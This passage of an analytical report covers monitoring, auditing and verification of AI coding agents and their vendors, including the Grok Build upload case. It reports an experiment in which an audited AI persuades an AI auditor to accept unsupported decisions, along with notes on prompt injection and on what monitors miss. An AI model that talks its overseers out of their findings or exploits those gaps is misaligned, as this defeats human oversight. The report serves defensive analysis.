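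Other monitors use the harness's hooks to log each action as it happens. SafeDep's *Gryph* describes a free tool that does this for six agents. Its developer had noticed Claude Code reading a .env file and then running a Python command while it worked on a public bug report, where a stranger could have planted instructions. It took a manual search to find out that Claude was checking which settings it needed. Gryph records file reads, file changes, commands and MCP calls in a database on the laptop. It marks reads of sensitive files and removes secrets from the text it captures. However, a hook logs only what the agent asked the harness to do, so if a test suite opens the .env file itself, the log will show only the test command.

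A program that monitors the operating system can, in principle, also detect that read. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026), a study for the security company SpecterOps, describes what such programs can record. On Linux, they can log file reads, but the volume is high. On Windows, an administrator has to turn on auditing for each chosen folder. On macOS, the standard record shows changes to files but not reads, and the more detailed record requires Full Disk Access, a permission that gives access to nearly all of a user's data. A monitor may therefore need wider access than the agent it watches.

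A gateway is a server that passes requests between a company's agents and the model providers. Whatever an agent reads goes to the model, so a gateway can capture it without any monitoring software on the laptop. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a gateway called Aperture collects agent logs from a whole organisation and Watcher analyses them. Gateways often also hold the company's keys for every AI provider it uses.

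Watcher also brings all this material together in a company dashboard. Apollo Research's *Security* states that each recorded session contains the developer's identity and the full conversation, including tool call results. Apollo acknowledges that this can include source code, file contents and any secrets the agent came across. Watcher can also list which agents each employee has installed. An illustration on Apollo's website shows the dashboard naming two people who use an unapproved agent.

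### What the files reveal

Kramer's inventory, published in August 2026, covers the files that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity leave on a laptop. The login files are the most directly useful to an intruder. A valid access token can let someone else act as the user, and a refresh token can extend that access after the first token expires. Other tokens reveal the user's email address and the company's workspace.

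Transcripts contain the user's requests, the names of internal servers and repositories, deployment procedures and sometimes credentials. They also show what the user plans to do next. Before coding agents, an intruder would have had to gather this information from several programs.

The settings files also list the folders the user has marked as trusted, the commands the agent can run without a prompt, the exceptions to its sandbox and the outside services it can reach. Someone who reads them learns which actions would go unnoticed.

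Kramer argues that these files are valuable even when they hold no passwords. That seems right, because a company can replace a leaked password in minutes but can't easily replace the layout of its network or a client's unreleased product. Kramer also writes that agent files are easier to read than browser data. The inventory lists what such files may contain but gives no figures for how often they do. SpecterOps sells security testing, and Blacklight is a tool for testers who imitate attackers.

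Real attackers have started looking for some of the same files. In October 2026, malware hidden in the gateway program LiteLLM searched for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

### What a central record adds

The best argument for a central record is that the local one may be gone when someone needs it. Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days, and an agent or an intruder may alter them sooner. According to an early report on the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used a stolen account to delete the records of the malicious release, which left investigators with less evidence. A copy on a server that the stolen account couldn't reach would have survived.

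A central record also lets a company search every developer's sessions at once. If a password turns up for sale, the security team can find every session in which an agent read it and replace any other credentials those sessions exposed.

SafeDep objects that sending every file read and command to a cloud service creates the kind of exposure the audit is meant to find. SafeDep makes a tool that stores its log locally, so the objection is partly a sales argument, but a simple calculation supports it. Suppose a company has 200 developers, and each laptop holds the last month of its developer's transcripts. An intruder who breaks into one laptop gets one developer-month of sessions. A central store that has kept everything for two years holds 200 × 24 = 4,800 developer-months.

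If *p* is the yearly chance of a break-in at any one laptop and *q* is the chance at the central store, the company can expect to lose 200*p* developer-months of transcripts a year from laptops and 4,800*q* from the store. The two losses are equal when *q* = *p*/24, so the store doubles the expected loss even if it is 24 times less likely to be broken into than a given laptop. If the company deleted central transcripts after a month, the store would hold only 200 developer-months and would double the expected loss only if it were as likely to be broken into as a given laptop.

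A well-run server may be far more than 24 times safer than a laptop. Old transcripts also become less useful to a thief as the company replaces its passwords. But a theft from the store exposes every developer at once, and a company might reasonably prefer several small losses to one large one.

### Security tools that became the way in

The best-known precedent is the SolarWinds attack. In 2020, investigators found that attackers had put malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' Orion, a product that companies and governments used to monitor their networks. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected update, and the attackers went on to break into a much smaller number, including several US government agencies. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so customers who installed them promptly were following good practice. Orion's broad access to their networks made it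 a useful starting point for the attackers.

Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws, had a similar failure in March 2026. Attackers had broken into its release system in late February. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the company then replaced its credentials incompletely, which left the attackers with some that still worked. On March 19, the attackers published a malicious version. They also changed what older version labels pointed to, so some customers ran the malicious code without choosing to update. The code stole secrets, then let the real scan finish normally. Aqua Security says it has no indication that its commercial products were affected.

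The European Commission was one victim. It received the compromised scanner through its normal updates, and CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers used it to obtain a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content, from a service that hosts websites for up to 71 clients. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports that the security company Mandiant estimated that the whole campaign affected more than 1,000 cloud environments.

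Monitoring also limited the damage at the Commission. Five days after the theft of the key, its security centre received alerts about unusual traffic and possible misuse of the account, and staff secured the key the next day. CERT-EU recommends more monitoring of the systems that build software and tighter limits on the credentials they hold.

Attackers also used Trivy to reach LiteLLM, which ran the scanner to check its own software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces two malicious releases on March 24 to that scanner. They were available for about 40 minutes. Help Net Security reports that an archive of data stolen in the attack was later linked to 2,488 corporate domains. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image used fixed versions of its components instead of fetching the newest ones.

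The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) traces LiteLLM's October compromise, its second, to a file the project published in May, which contained the master key to an experimental agent platform. The team flagged the key, but nobody revoked it. On October 10, an attacker used it to reach the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. The platform needed a token only to propose code changes, but this one gave access to every repository. A malicious release followed on October 21 and was downloaded about 49,000 times. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own release system built and signed it.

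A breach at a company that makes monitoring tools can also expose its customers' credentials. Braintrust, which sells tools for evaluating and observing AI systems, discovered in May 2026 that hackers had broken into one of its cloud accounts and probably reached customers' API keys for AI models. At least one customer was affected, and three others reported suspicious jumps in usage, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every evaluation, observability and gateway tool a company adopts becomes "a credential warehouse".

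Some of these tools exposed secrets without an attacker. In March, a bug in LiteLLM's safety checks could write users' keys in plain text to logs and traces that other staff could read. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes another flaw, since fixed, that let a user with read-only access take over the gateway.

Watcher, Gryph and AgentsView appear in none of these incidents, and the attackers' main target was usually credentials, not transcripts. Two dangers still apply to such tools. An attacker who replaces the code of a monitor running under the developer's account can read whatever the developer can read. A store of transcripts also contains credentials, even if nobody meant to put them there. Running the monitor in a container, giving it no keys of its own and waiting a few days before installing updates would reduce the first danger, although waiting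 also delays security fixes.

### The developer as the person watched

The transcript records the developer as well as the agent, although makers describe these products as tools for watching agents. Apollo says that Watcher captures no screen images or keystrokes and does not record what developers do outside the agent. It does capture everything they type to the agent, which may include questions that show what they don't understand, complaints about a colleague's code and occasional private matters.

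Watcher can also reveal working hours. When it reports under a person's credentials, it sends a status message every 15 minutes, with extra ones when the machine wakes or, on a Mac, goes to sleep. These messages help a company check that the monitor is running, and they contain no prompts or file names. Watcher deletes most of them after about eight days, but a manager could still use them to see when someone started work.

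In the EU, the GDPR allows employers to monitor work systems, but they need a legal basis. Consent rarely qualifies, since most employees can't freely refuse, so employers usually rely on a legitimate interest, such as security, which they must weigh against employees' privacy. They must also tell staff what they collect and why, collect only the data that purpose requires, and delete it when they no longer need it. If the monitoring is likely to affect people seriously, they must assess the risks in advance. An employer that collected transcripts to find leaks could not simply reuse them to rank its developers.

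The European Court of Human Rights set similar limits in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a case about a company that read an engineer's private messages on a work account. The court ruled for the engineer, partly because the Romanian courts had not checked whether the company had warned him about the extent of the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method. By that reasoning, an employer that reads every transcript would have to explain why a list of actions was not enough. In Germany, an employer with a works council also needs the council's agreement to use software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

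American law is looser. Federal law generally lets employers monitor their own systems for business reasons or with consent, though some states, including New York, require written notice. But a client's monitor on a freelancer's personal laptop could also record work for other clients.

Several features can reduce the intrusion, and each has limits:

- **Access requests.** If an employer turns on Watcher's content controls, the security team sees flagged actions and the reasons for them, but has to get approval before opening a full transcript. A log, on by default, records who read whose sessions. This discourages casual browsing, provided that someone other than the readers checks the log.
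- **Redaction.** Gryph removes secrets before it stores anything. Watcher's documentation describes redaction for messages sent to Slack, a workplace chat service, and warns that secrets in unusual formats can get through. Redaction also leaves the developer's questions and plans untouched.
- **Self-hosting.** A company can run Watcher on its own servers, and Apollo then receives no session data unless the company shares it. But the server still sends session content to model providers for scoring. With the default settings these are OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company that uses only Claude Code would be sending its code to OpenAI as well. Self-hosting also does nothing to protect developers from their employer.
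- **Short retention.** By default, Watcher keeps session content indefinitely. An administrator can have it delete sessions that have been inactive for a set period of between 7 and 365 days. Written explanations of some scores stay behind, as do the original texts of notifications, and both can quote the session. Backups are unaffected too.

Developers who find the monitoring excessive may switch to an agent the company can't see, perhaps on a personal account. An inventory of installed agents might reveal this on a work laptop, but not on a private one.

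### The least access that each purpose needs

Most purposes require much less than a full transcript. The limits in this table are based on the kinds of monitor and the incidents described above. A company handling medical or military data might choose stricter limits.

| Purpose | Least the tool must read | Must it write or block? | Where the data should stay | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
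| Adding up usage and cost | Token counts, model names and times | No | The laptop; team totals can go to the employer | About a year |
| Helping developers find their own old sessions | Their own transcripts | No | The laptop | No longer than the original transcripts |
| Finding unapproved agents | Names and versions of installed agents | No | The employer's server | Until the next inventory |
| Recording what agents did | File names, destinations, times, and commands with secrets removed | It adds to its own log | A server that neither the agent nor the developer can alter | About a year |
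| Stopping a dangerous action | The user's request, the proposed action and facts about its target | It must block | The laptop or the reviewer's server | The text until the decision; the decision for about a year |
| Spotting harm that builds up over a session | Recent parts of the transcript | No | The employer's server and one model provider | About 30 days |
| Catching other programs that read credentials | Program name, file name and time, for listed folders only | No | The employer's server | About 90 days |
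| Investigating a known incident | Transcripts of the affected sessions | No | The employer's server, opened by approved request | Until the case closes |

Only one of these purposes requires the power to block, and only three require conversation text beyond the user's request. A product that combines them all needs the widest permission in every column, which is a reason to buy or switch on the functions separately.

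The retention periods reflect how long attackers went unnoticed. The LiteLLM attacker used the leaked key 11 days before the malicious release, and the Trivy attackers had been inside for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have deleted the earliest records of both attacks, while a 30-day limit would have kept them. Customers ran the malicious SolarWinds updates for months before anyone found out, which supports keeping a bare record of actions for about a year. This record is much safer to keep than transcripts, but it still needs protection because agents sometimes write passwords into commands.

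Some of these limits are hard to apply today. AgentsView has to open whole transcripts even to add up costs, because the harness stores token counts in the same files as the conversation. Makers of coding agents could fix this by writing the counts and the list of actions to separate files. Independent review also conflicts with privacy. Using another company's model to review the agent may avoid shared blind spots, but it gives a second provider a copy of the session.

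### Measuring the net effect

A rough formula shows what a company would need to know. Suppose it would suffer *n* leaks a year without a monitor, each costing *L* on average, and the monitor prevents a share *r* of that cost. Let *q* be the yearly chance that someone breaks into the monitor, *V* the resulting loss and *C* the cost of running it. The yearly net benefit is then:

*nrL* − *qV* − *C*

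If four leaks a year cost €20,000 each, a monitor that prevents a quarter of that cost saves €20,000 a year. If theft of the central record would cost €2 million, a 1% yearly chance of a break-in cancels that saving, even before the cost of running the monitor. If shorter retention cut the loss from theft to €200,000, the break-even chance would rise to 10%. These numbers are invented, and real ones are scarce.

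Apollo Research reports that Watcher adds 3–5% to the cost of running an agent, which is part of *C* in the formula. Watcher's published catch rate is not *r*, because catching an action saves money only if the action would have caused a loss and the warning comes in time to prevent it. Neither figure helps estimate *q* or *V*.

Companies could measure several of the missing quantities themselves. They could count the working credentials in their central record, and plant fake secrets in many formats to see how many the redaction misses. Decoy credentials placed only in the record would show whether an intruder had read it. Companies could also check the access log to see how often staff opened a transcript because of an incident and how often for other reasons. Makers could publish how many break-ins they have had, along with their number of customers and years in service.

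The most useful experiment would compare different amounts of recording. A company could randomly assign teams to keep no extra record, a log of actions or full transcripts, and then stage the same harmless leak in each. Investigators who did not know the answer would try to work out which files the agent had read and which credentials needed replacing. The company would compare their accuracy and speed across the three groups. If investigators with only the log of actions did as well as those with full transcripts, the company would have little security reason to collect the transcripts.

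## Who can check the vendors and the auditors?

A company can run experiments on a monitor it controls, but not on the servers of its coding agent's vendor, so it mostly has to take the vendor's word about what data the vendor collects and how long it keeps it. A researcher's test of Grok Build in July 2026 showed what an outsider with a laptop can and can't check.

### What Grok Build sent

Grok Build is a command-line coding agent from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and also calls itself SpaceXAI. According to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*, xAI had marketed the tool with the claim that "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session". The claim could not have been literally true, since the model runs on xAI's servers.

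cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, reported much more traffic than a model needs. cereblab, a pseudonymous researcher, ran version 0.2.93 on a personal machine and sent its traffic through a proxy that could decrypt it. The test projects held fake passwords and files with unique markers, so any marker in the traffic identified the file it came from.

When Grok Build read a .env file, the fake passwords in it went to the model unredacted. This was unsurprising, since the same could happen with other agents. But a copy also went into a session archive for xAI's cloud storage.

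In a separate test, cereblab told Grok Build to reply "OK" and open no files. The agent still uploaded the whole repository to storage as a Git bundle, a single file containing a project's tracked files and their history. When cereblab rebuilt the project from the intercepted bundle, it found the planted file, word for word. A second, unrelated project gave the same result. Because the bundle included the history, it would also have contained any password that a developer had committed and later deleted.

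The most widely quoted numbers come from a test on a 12 GB repository of random files. Grok Build sent 5.10 GiB to storage and about 192 KB to the model, and the upload was still running when cereblab stopped recording. The ratio, about 27,800 to one, depends on the size of the repository the tester chose, and a usage limit cut off the model's side of the session. The Next Web therefore reads too much into the ratio when it describes it as the excess over what the task required. The recovered file is better evidence because it shows that Grok Build uploaded a file the agent never opened.

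Other people found the same behaviour. According to Hindustan Times' *Why Elon Musk's xAI is facing backlash*, a software security expert named Hari took the program apart and reported that it uploaded a complete codebase in a session with no tool calls. Another user, running an identical copy of the program, found 339 queued uploads in its local logs. One session had treated the user's entire home directory as the project. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes someone who reported that the program uploaded their SSH keys, password manager database and photos in this way. cereblab's own captures establish only that tracked files and their history left the machine.

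Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the upload. The setting controlled whether xAI could train on the data, and xAI's server kept signaling to the program that uploads were enabled.

### What xAI changed, and what nobody has shown

On July 13, the day after cereblab published, the same version of Grok Build stopped uploading repositories. In six retests, cereblab saw no uploads to storage. The program on the laptop had not changed, but xAI's server was now sending it an instruction to skip the upload. The Hacker News reports that a later version, 0.2.99, still contained the upload code, so xAI could have turned uploads back on without sending anyone an update.

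xAI responded on X instead of issuing a security advisory. It said it had never kept code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements, and it told other users to run a command called /privacy. cereblab tested that command and found that it changed what xAI undertook to keep, while the program sent the same data as before. Musk promised that everything users had uploaded would be "completely and utterly deleted".

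On July 15, xAI published the source code of the harness. It also acknowledged keeping coding data by default during the early beta for users without a zero-retention agreement, according to CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement*. xAI said it had always respected users' choice to disable uploads. This seems to contradict cereblab's test, but both could be true if xAI meant a different control. One user found a configuration file setting that did block the repository upload, but this could help only people who knew about the upload.

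xAI has not explained why it collected whole repositories, how many people it affected or how long it kept the data. Nobody outside the company has shown that xAI trained on the code or that its staff read it, and cereblab is careful to claim neither. Nor has anyone shown that xAI deleted it. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) lists independent verification of the deletion among the open questions, and points out that developers may need to replace exposed credentials whatever xAI does.

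The closest thing to an official response on record is an entry in the OECD's incident database, *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026), which classifies the uploads as an incident that caused actual harm. But an AI system wrote the assessment from news coverage, and a notice above it says it should not be treated as the OECD's view, so no authority has endorsed the finding.

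### What each kind of check can establish

Outsiders have several ways to check a vendor, and each leaves something open:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic capture | What one version sent during the test | What the vendor kept, read or trained on |
| Open client code | How the published harness selects and sends files | Whether the installed program came from that code |
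| Reproducible build | That the installed program matches the published code | What the vendor's servers do |
| Paid penetration test | Flaws that the testers found in the agreed scope and time | Flaws outside the scope, and intended behaviour that users would object to |
| Compliance certificate | An auditor's opinion on a company's controls | Whether the product does what customers expect |
| Inspection of servers | What the vendor stores in the systems it opens to the inspector | Copies in systems the inspector never sees |

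Traffic capture is cheap and repeatable, but easy to get wrong. cereblab measured only one process and missed another that sent data directly to Google's storage, so it first concluded that the large uploads had failed. It later retracted that conclusion. In 2025, the network security company Chaser Systems studied seven agents for *What data do coding agents send, and where to?* and ran into a similar problem. Some components ignored the proxy settings, so the testers put each agent in a closed network where all traffic had to pass through their equipment.

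Even a perfect capture of an agent's traffic can't show what the vendor does with the data it receives. When Chaser Systems turned on the option that let OpenAI train on Codex conversations, it saw no change in the traffic. A capture is also out of date as soon as the vendor changes a setting on its server, as xAI did in a single day.

Still, traffic captures are good at showing which products behave differently. In cereblab's comparison, Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Google's Gemini sent none while idle, but a usage limit ended its more realistic test. Chaser Systems had included both Cursor and GitHub Copilot in its traffic study, so *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* seems too pessimistic in listing them as impossible to verify from outside. That article comes from Arize, which sells software for recording what agents do.

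Publishing Grok Build's source code only partly helped outsiders check the program. *Grok Build Is Now Open Source* (2026) describes an attempt to match the official version 0.2.102 to the published code. The program reported an internal revision number that did not exist in the public repository. Someone who reads the public code therefore can't be sure it is the code on their laptop, though the mismatch is not evidence of tampering. xAI's digital signature confirms who distributed the program, but not which source code it was built from. The public history also begins with the open-source release, so nobody can compare the published code with the version cereblab tested.

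Gergely writes in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that secret uploads would be visible in Codex because its harness is open source. But this applies to the program a developer downloads only if somebody has confirmed that it matches the published code.

A reproducible build lets outsiders confirm that the official download was made from the published source code. The vendor publishes the code along with the exact tools and settings it used, and anyone who repeats the process should get an identical file. They can check this by comparing the two files' hashes, short fingerprints calculated from the whole file that differ if even one byte does. As of July, xAI had not published complete instructions for such a build.

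None of these methods can test xAI's promise to delete data, because that data is on its servers. An inspector could open ordinary accounts, upload projects containing unique markers, and ask xAI to delete them. The inspector could later search for the markers if xAI gave access to its storage, backups and training data. Any marker found would disprove the deletion, but a search that found none would be good evidence only if it covered every place a copy might be, and usually only the vendor knows where those places are.

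### Who paid, who chose the tests and who could publish

An inspection of this kind needs the vendor's permission, so the vendor generally chooses the inspector. Penetration tests have the same weakness. Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode are a fairly good example of one. Anthropic describes a two-week pilot that covered broad failures, data theft and threats to safety. Apollo kept the retest attacks secret, so Anthropic could not tune its reviewer to them.

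But the results appeared in Anthropic's own announcement that auto mode would become the default. Anthropic does not say there who paid for the pilot, or whether Apollo could have published a bad result without permission. Apollo has also evaluated models for OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, and sells Watcher, an alternative to the reviewer it was testing. Apollo has a reason to be lenient if it wants more work from Anthropic, but its competing product gives it a reason to find faults. These interests do not necessarily cancel out.

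Anthropic commissioned the prompt injection tests from Trajectory Labs, which likewise kept its scenarios from Anthropic. Hidden test cases protect against a vendor that prepares for the test. They do nothing about a vendor that commissions several tests and publishes the one it likes. Suppose five firms test a mediocre product and each has a 20% chance of reaching a flattering result by luck. The chance that at least one does so is:

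1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but readers could rule it out only if vendors announced each test in advance and published every result.

cereblab chose the tests and published them without asking xAI. Readers don't know who cereblab is, so they can't look for conflicts of interest either. That matters less than it would for Apollo, because cereblab released the captured files, instructions for repeating the test and a list of claims it had not proved. An auditor's independence matters most when nobody else can repeat the work, which is the normal situation inside a vendor's servers.

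There is experimental evidence that payment affects what auditors report. Strange Loop Canon's newsletter article *Who Audits the Auditors?* cites a study of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. For a random selection of factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

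The study changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging a coding agent. Still, all of the changes could be made in software testing. Vendors could pay into a common fund that assigned testers to products, and a second team could repeat a sample of the tests.

### Compliance certificates and the Delve dispute

Many buyers never see a technical test. They ask for a SOC 2 report, for which the company being examined pays an accountant to give an opinion on whether its security controls meet a standard set of criteria. A Type 1 report covers the controls as they stood on one date, and a Type 2 report covers how they worked over several months.

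A clean SOC 2 report might not have warned anyone about Grok Build. Auditors typically examine a sample of evidence, such as records of who can log in to which system, and do not normally record a product's traffic. A company can securely store repositories that its customers never knew they had sent.

In March 2026 an anonymous post gave some buyers reason to doubt even the limited assurance these reports offer. The post, DeepDelver's *Delve*, accused a San Francisco start-up of the same name of arranging fraudulent audit reports for its customers. Delve sells software that automates preparation for SOC 2 and similar certificates. DeepDelver claimed to work for a Delve customer and based the allegations partly on a leaked spreadsheet of audit reports. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the alleged faults included conclusions written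 before the observation period had ended and controls marked as effective without evidence that anyone had tested them. If the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may have relied on such reports.

Delve denies this. In its *response to misleading claims*, Delve said it does not issue compliance reports. According to Delve, its platform collects evidence and provides a draft report for the customer to edit, then independent licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final version. Delve described the supposedly pre-filled evidence as standard templates. TechInformed reports that customers can bring their own auditor or use one from Delve's network. Four days after its first reply, Delve offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests. According to a report carried by Infinity Compliance, Delve has since parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed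 it.

The accusations come from an anonymous critic and remain unproved. But Delve's own description of its service should concern a buyer, because one company helps the customer pass the audit, supplies the draft report and may introduce the auditor. An auditor who relied on Delve's dashboard alone would see only the evidence Delve had gathered. The auditors' working papers could settle much of the dispute, since they should record what each auditor tested and when.

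The companies whose certificates Delve had handled included LiteLLM, the maker of the AI gateway that attackers compromised in March and October. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announces that the company has since repeated the process with an independent auditor and another compliance company, Vanta. There is no evidence that a faulty audit led to either break-in, and even a certificate from an honest audit might not have revealed the compromised scanner or the unrevoked key behind them.

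### Whether one AI can talk another out of its findings

Auditors sample evidence because reading all of it would take too long. An AI auditor could read every log and setting, which makes it an attractive replacement. Strange Loop Canon's experiment tested whether the system being audited could persuade an AI auditor to change its assessment.

The study used 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and the disclosures that developers publish about their models. In each case, an AI system called the actor had made a decision with some supporting evidence, but not enough to satisfy the written policy. An AI auditor read the file and gave a private first verdict. In most versions, the actor could then respond before the auditor gave its final verdict. A scorer checked whether the response contained any new evidence.

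In one case, the actor wanted to certify a model that had performed well overall but poorly for some small-business customers. The auditor correctly objected that the policy required either disclosure or an approved remedy. The actor acknowledged the gap, proposed disclosing it, and suggested leaving the rest to follow-up testing.

In 12% of cases, the auditor changed its verdict from suspicious or negative to "compliant" or "compliant with caveats" even though the actor had added no evidence. The rate fell to 4% when the auditor's instructions included a reminder to stay independent and not to accept a polished explanation in place of evidence. The remaining failures all involved model disclosures, especially where the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning and aim its reply at the unresolved question.

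When the actor could not respond, the auditor wrongly accepted none of 25 cases, which supports Strange Loop Canon's explanation only moderately. If the true error rate were 12% with or without a response, 25 cases would still produce no errors about 4% of the time. The effect of the reminder is less certain. In groups of 25, for example, a fall from 12% to 4% would mean one error instead of three. The article also does not name the models, so nobody can tell whether the result applies to the ones companies use today.

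An auditor who changes a verdict after hearing the client's argument has not necessarily failed. Human auditors let clients answer a draft report because the auditor may have misread something, and a good argument can justify changing a verdict even if it contains no new facts. Strange Loop Canon accepts this but suggests a rule for cases where the auditor objected that the evidence did not support a claim. The verdict should change only when the actor supplies the evidence, or when the auditor withdraws the requirement and explains why. A reader could then at least see which had happened. Auto mode goes further and withholds the agent's explanations from its reviewer altogether, which is easier for a single command than for an audit that takes weeks.

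### How accounting and web certificates deal with the problem

If auditors need checking, so do the people who check them, and the chain could go on indefinitely. Accounting and web security have each found a workable place to end it.

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The year before, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. The United States responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and required it to inspect audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund the board, so it does not depend on the accounting firms for its income.

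The inspectors re-examine some of a firm's audits. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, they found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. These figures overstate how often company accounts are wrong, because the board deliberately picks many of the riskier audits and a badly supported opinion can still be correct. Buyers of security certificates do not have comparable figures.

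Inspections of auditors can also fail. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because senior staff had used stolen lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board that inspects auditors, imposed the penalty. The commission itself answers to Congress and the courts. The final checks are therefore made by public institutions, which can be wrong but which the audited companies don't choose or pay.

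Web security relies on public scrutiny instead. A web certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real owner of a site. Many companies, called certificate authorities, can issue one for any site, so a single careless authority can endanger users of any site. In 2011 intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar created a false certificate for Google, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of Gmail users in Iran. Browser makers already required authorities to pass regular audits, but a user discovered the false certificate when their browser displayed a warning.

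Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list new certificates. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates unless they come with proof that a log has accepted them. A log hashes its entries and repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single value remains. Changing any old entry would change that value. Checking that one certificate is in a log of *n* entries takes about log₂ *n* hashes, or roughly 30 for a billion certificates.

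A site's owner can watch the logs for certificates it never requested, although the logs do not prevent false certificates from being issued. In 2015 Google used them to discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission, and browsers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. The system works only if people check the logs and compare what they see, since a dishonest log operator could show different versions to different people.

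Parts of both systems would suit coding agents. Vendors could record the hash of every release in a public log, together with the settings their servers send to the program. Researchers would then have seen xAI turn off repository uploads, and would see if it turned them back on. Apple already does something similar for Private Cloud Compute, where a device sends data only to servers running software that Apple has listed in a public log. But a log can't prove that a company deleted its old copies, and nobody could publish private transcripts the way authorities publish certificates, so inspectors would need access to check deletions and transcripts.

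The inspection model is harder to copy because inspectors need an agreed standard. Accountants have one, but the makers of automated reviewers each define a dangerous action differently, so an inspector could find that a test was careless but not that the product had failed.

### Proposals for auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by the policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, calls for outside auditors with secure access to information that AI companies do not publish. It defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited length at the lowest to continuous verification at the highest, which should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Stating the level would stop a company from presenting a two-week test as a full inspection. But few companies would volunteer for the top level, and the methods it needs are still immature.

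Companies that sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks, with exceptions, for instance when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. The code focuses on dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. These tests could miss a harness that quietly uploads a developer's repository, because the fault is in the software around the model.

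### What would justify trust in an auditor

An auditor's approval is informative only if the auditor would have refused it to a bad product. Suppose that 80% of vendors handle data properly and that an auditor approves 98% of those. If the same auditor also approves 90% of the others, a vendor with its approval has this chance of being sound:

(0.8 × 0.98) ÷ (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 81%

A buyer who didn't know about the audit would have put the chance that the vendor was sound at 80%. If the auditor approved only 20% of unsound vendors, its approval would raise that chance to 95%.

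Nobody publishes that approval rate for the firms that test coding agents, but a public body could measure it. It could prepare copies of a harness and a test server, leave some sound, and plant a known fault in each of the others. One copy might upload files the agent never opened, and another might keep data after a user deleted it. Auditors would examine the copies without knowing which had faults, and the body would publish how many faults each firm caught and how often it raised a false alarm. The test would need to be fairly large, because a firm that caught 16 faults out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

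Auditors may work harder when they know someone is testing them, so the body should also repeat a sample of their paid audits without warning, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Until somebody does this, buyers can ask a firm for its contract terms about publication, a list of everyone who pays it, and the number of clients it has failed. If a firm has never failed a client, buyers can't tell from its certificates whether its clients were unusually good or its standards were very low.
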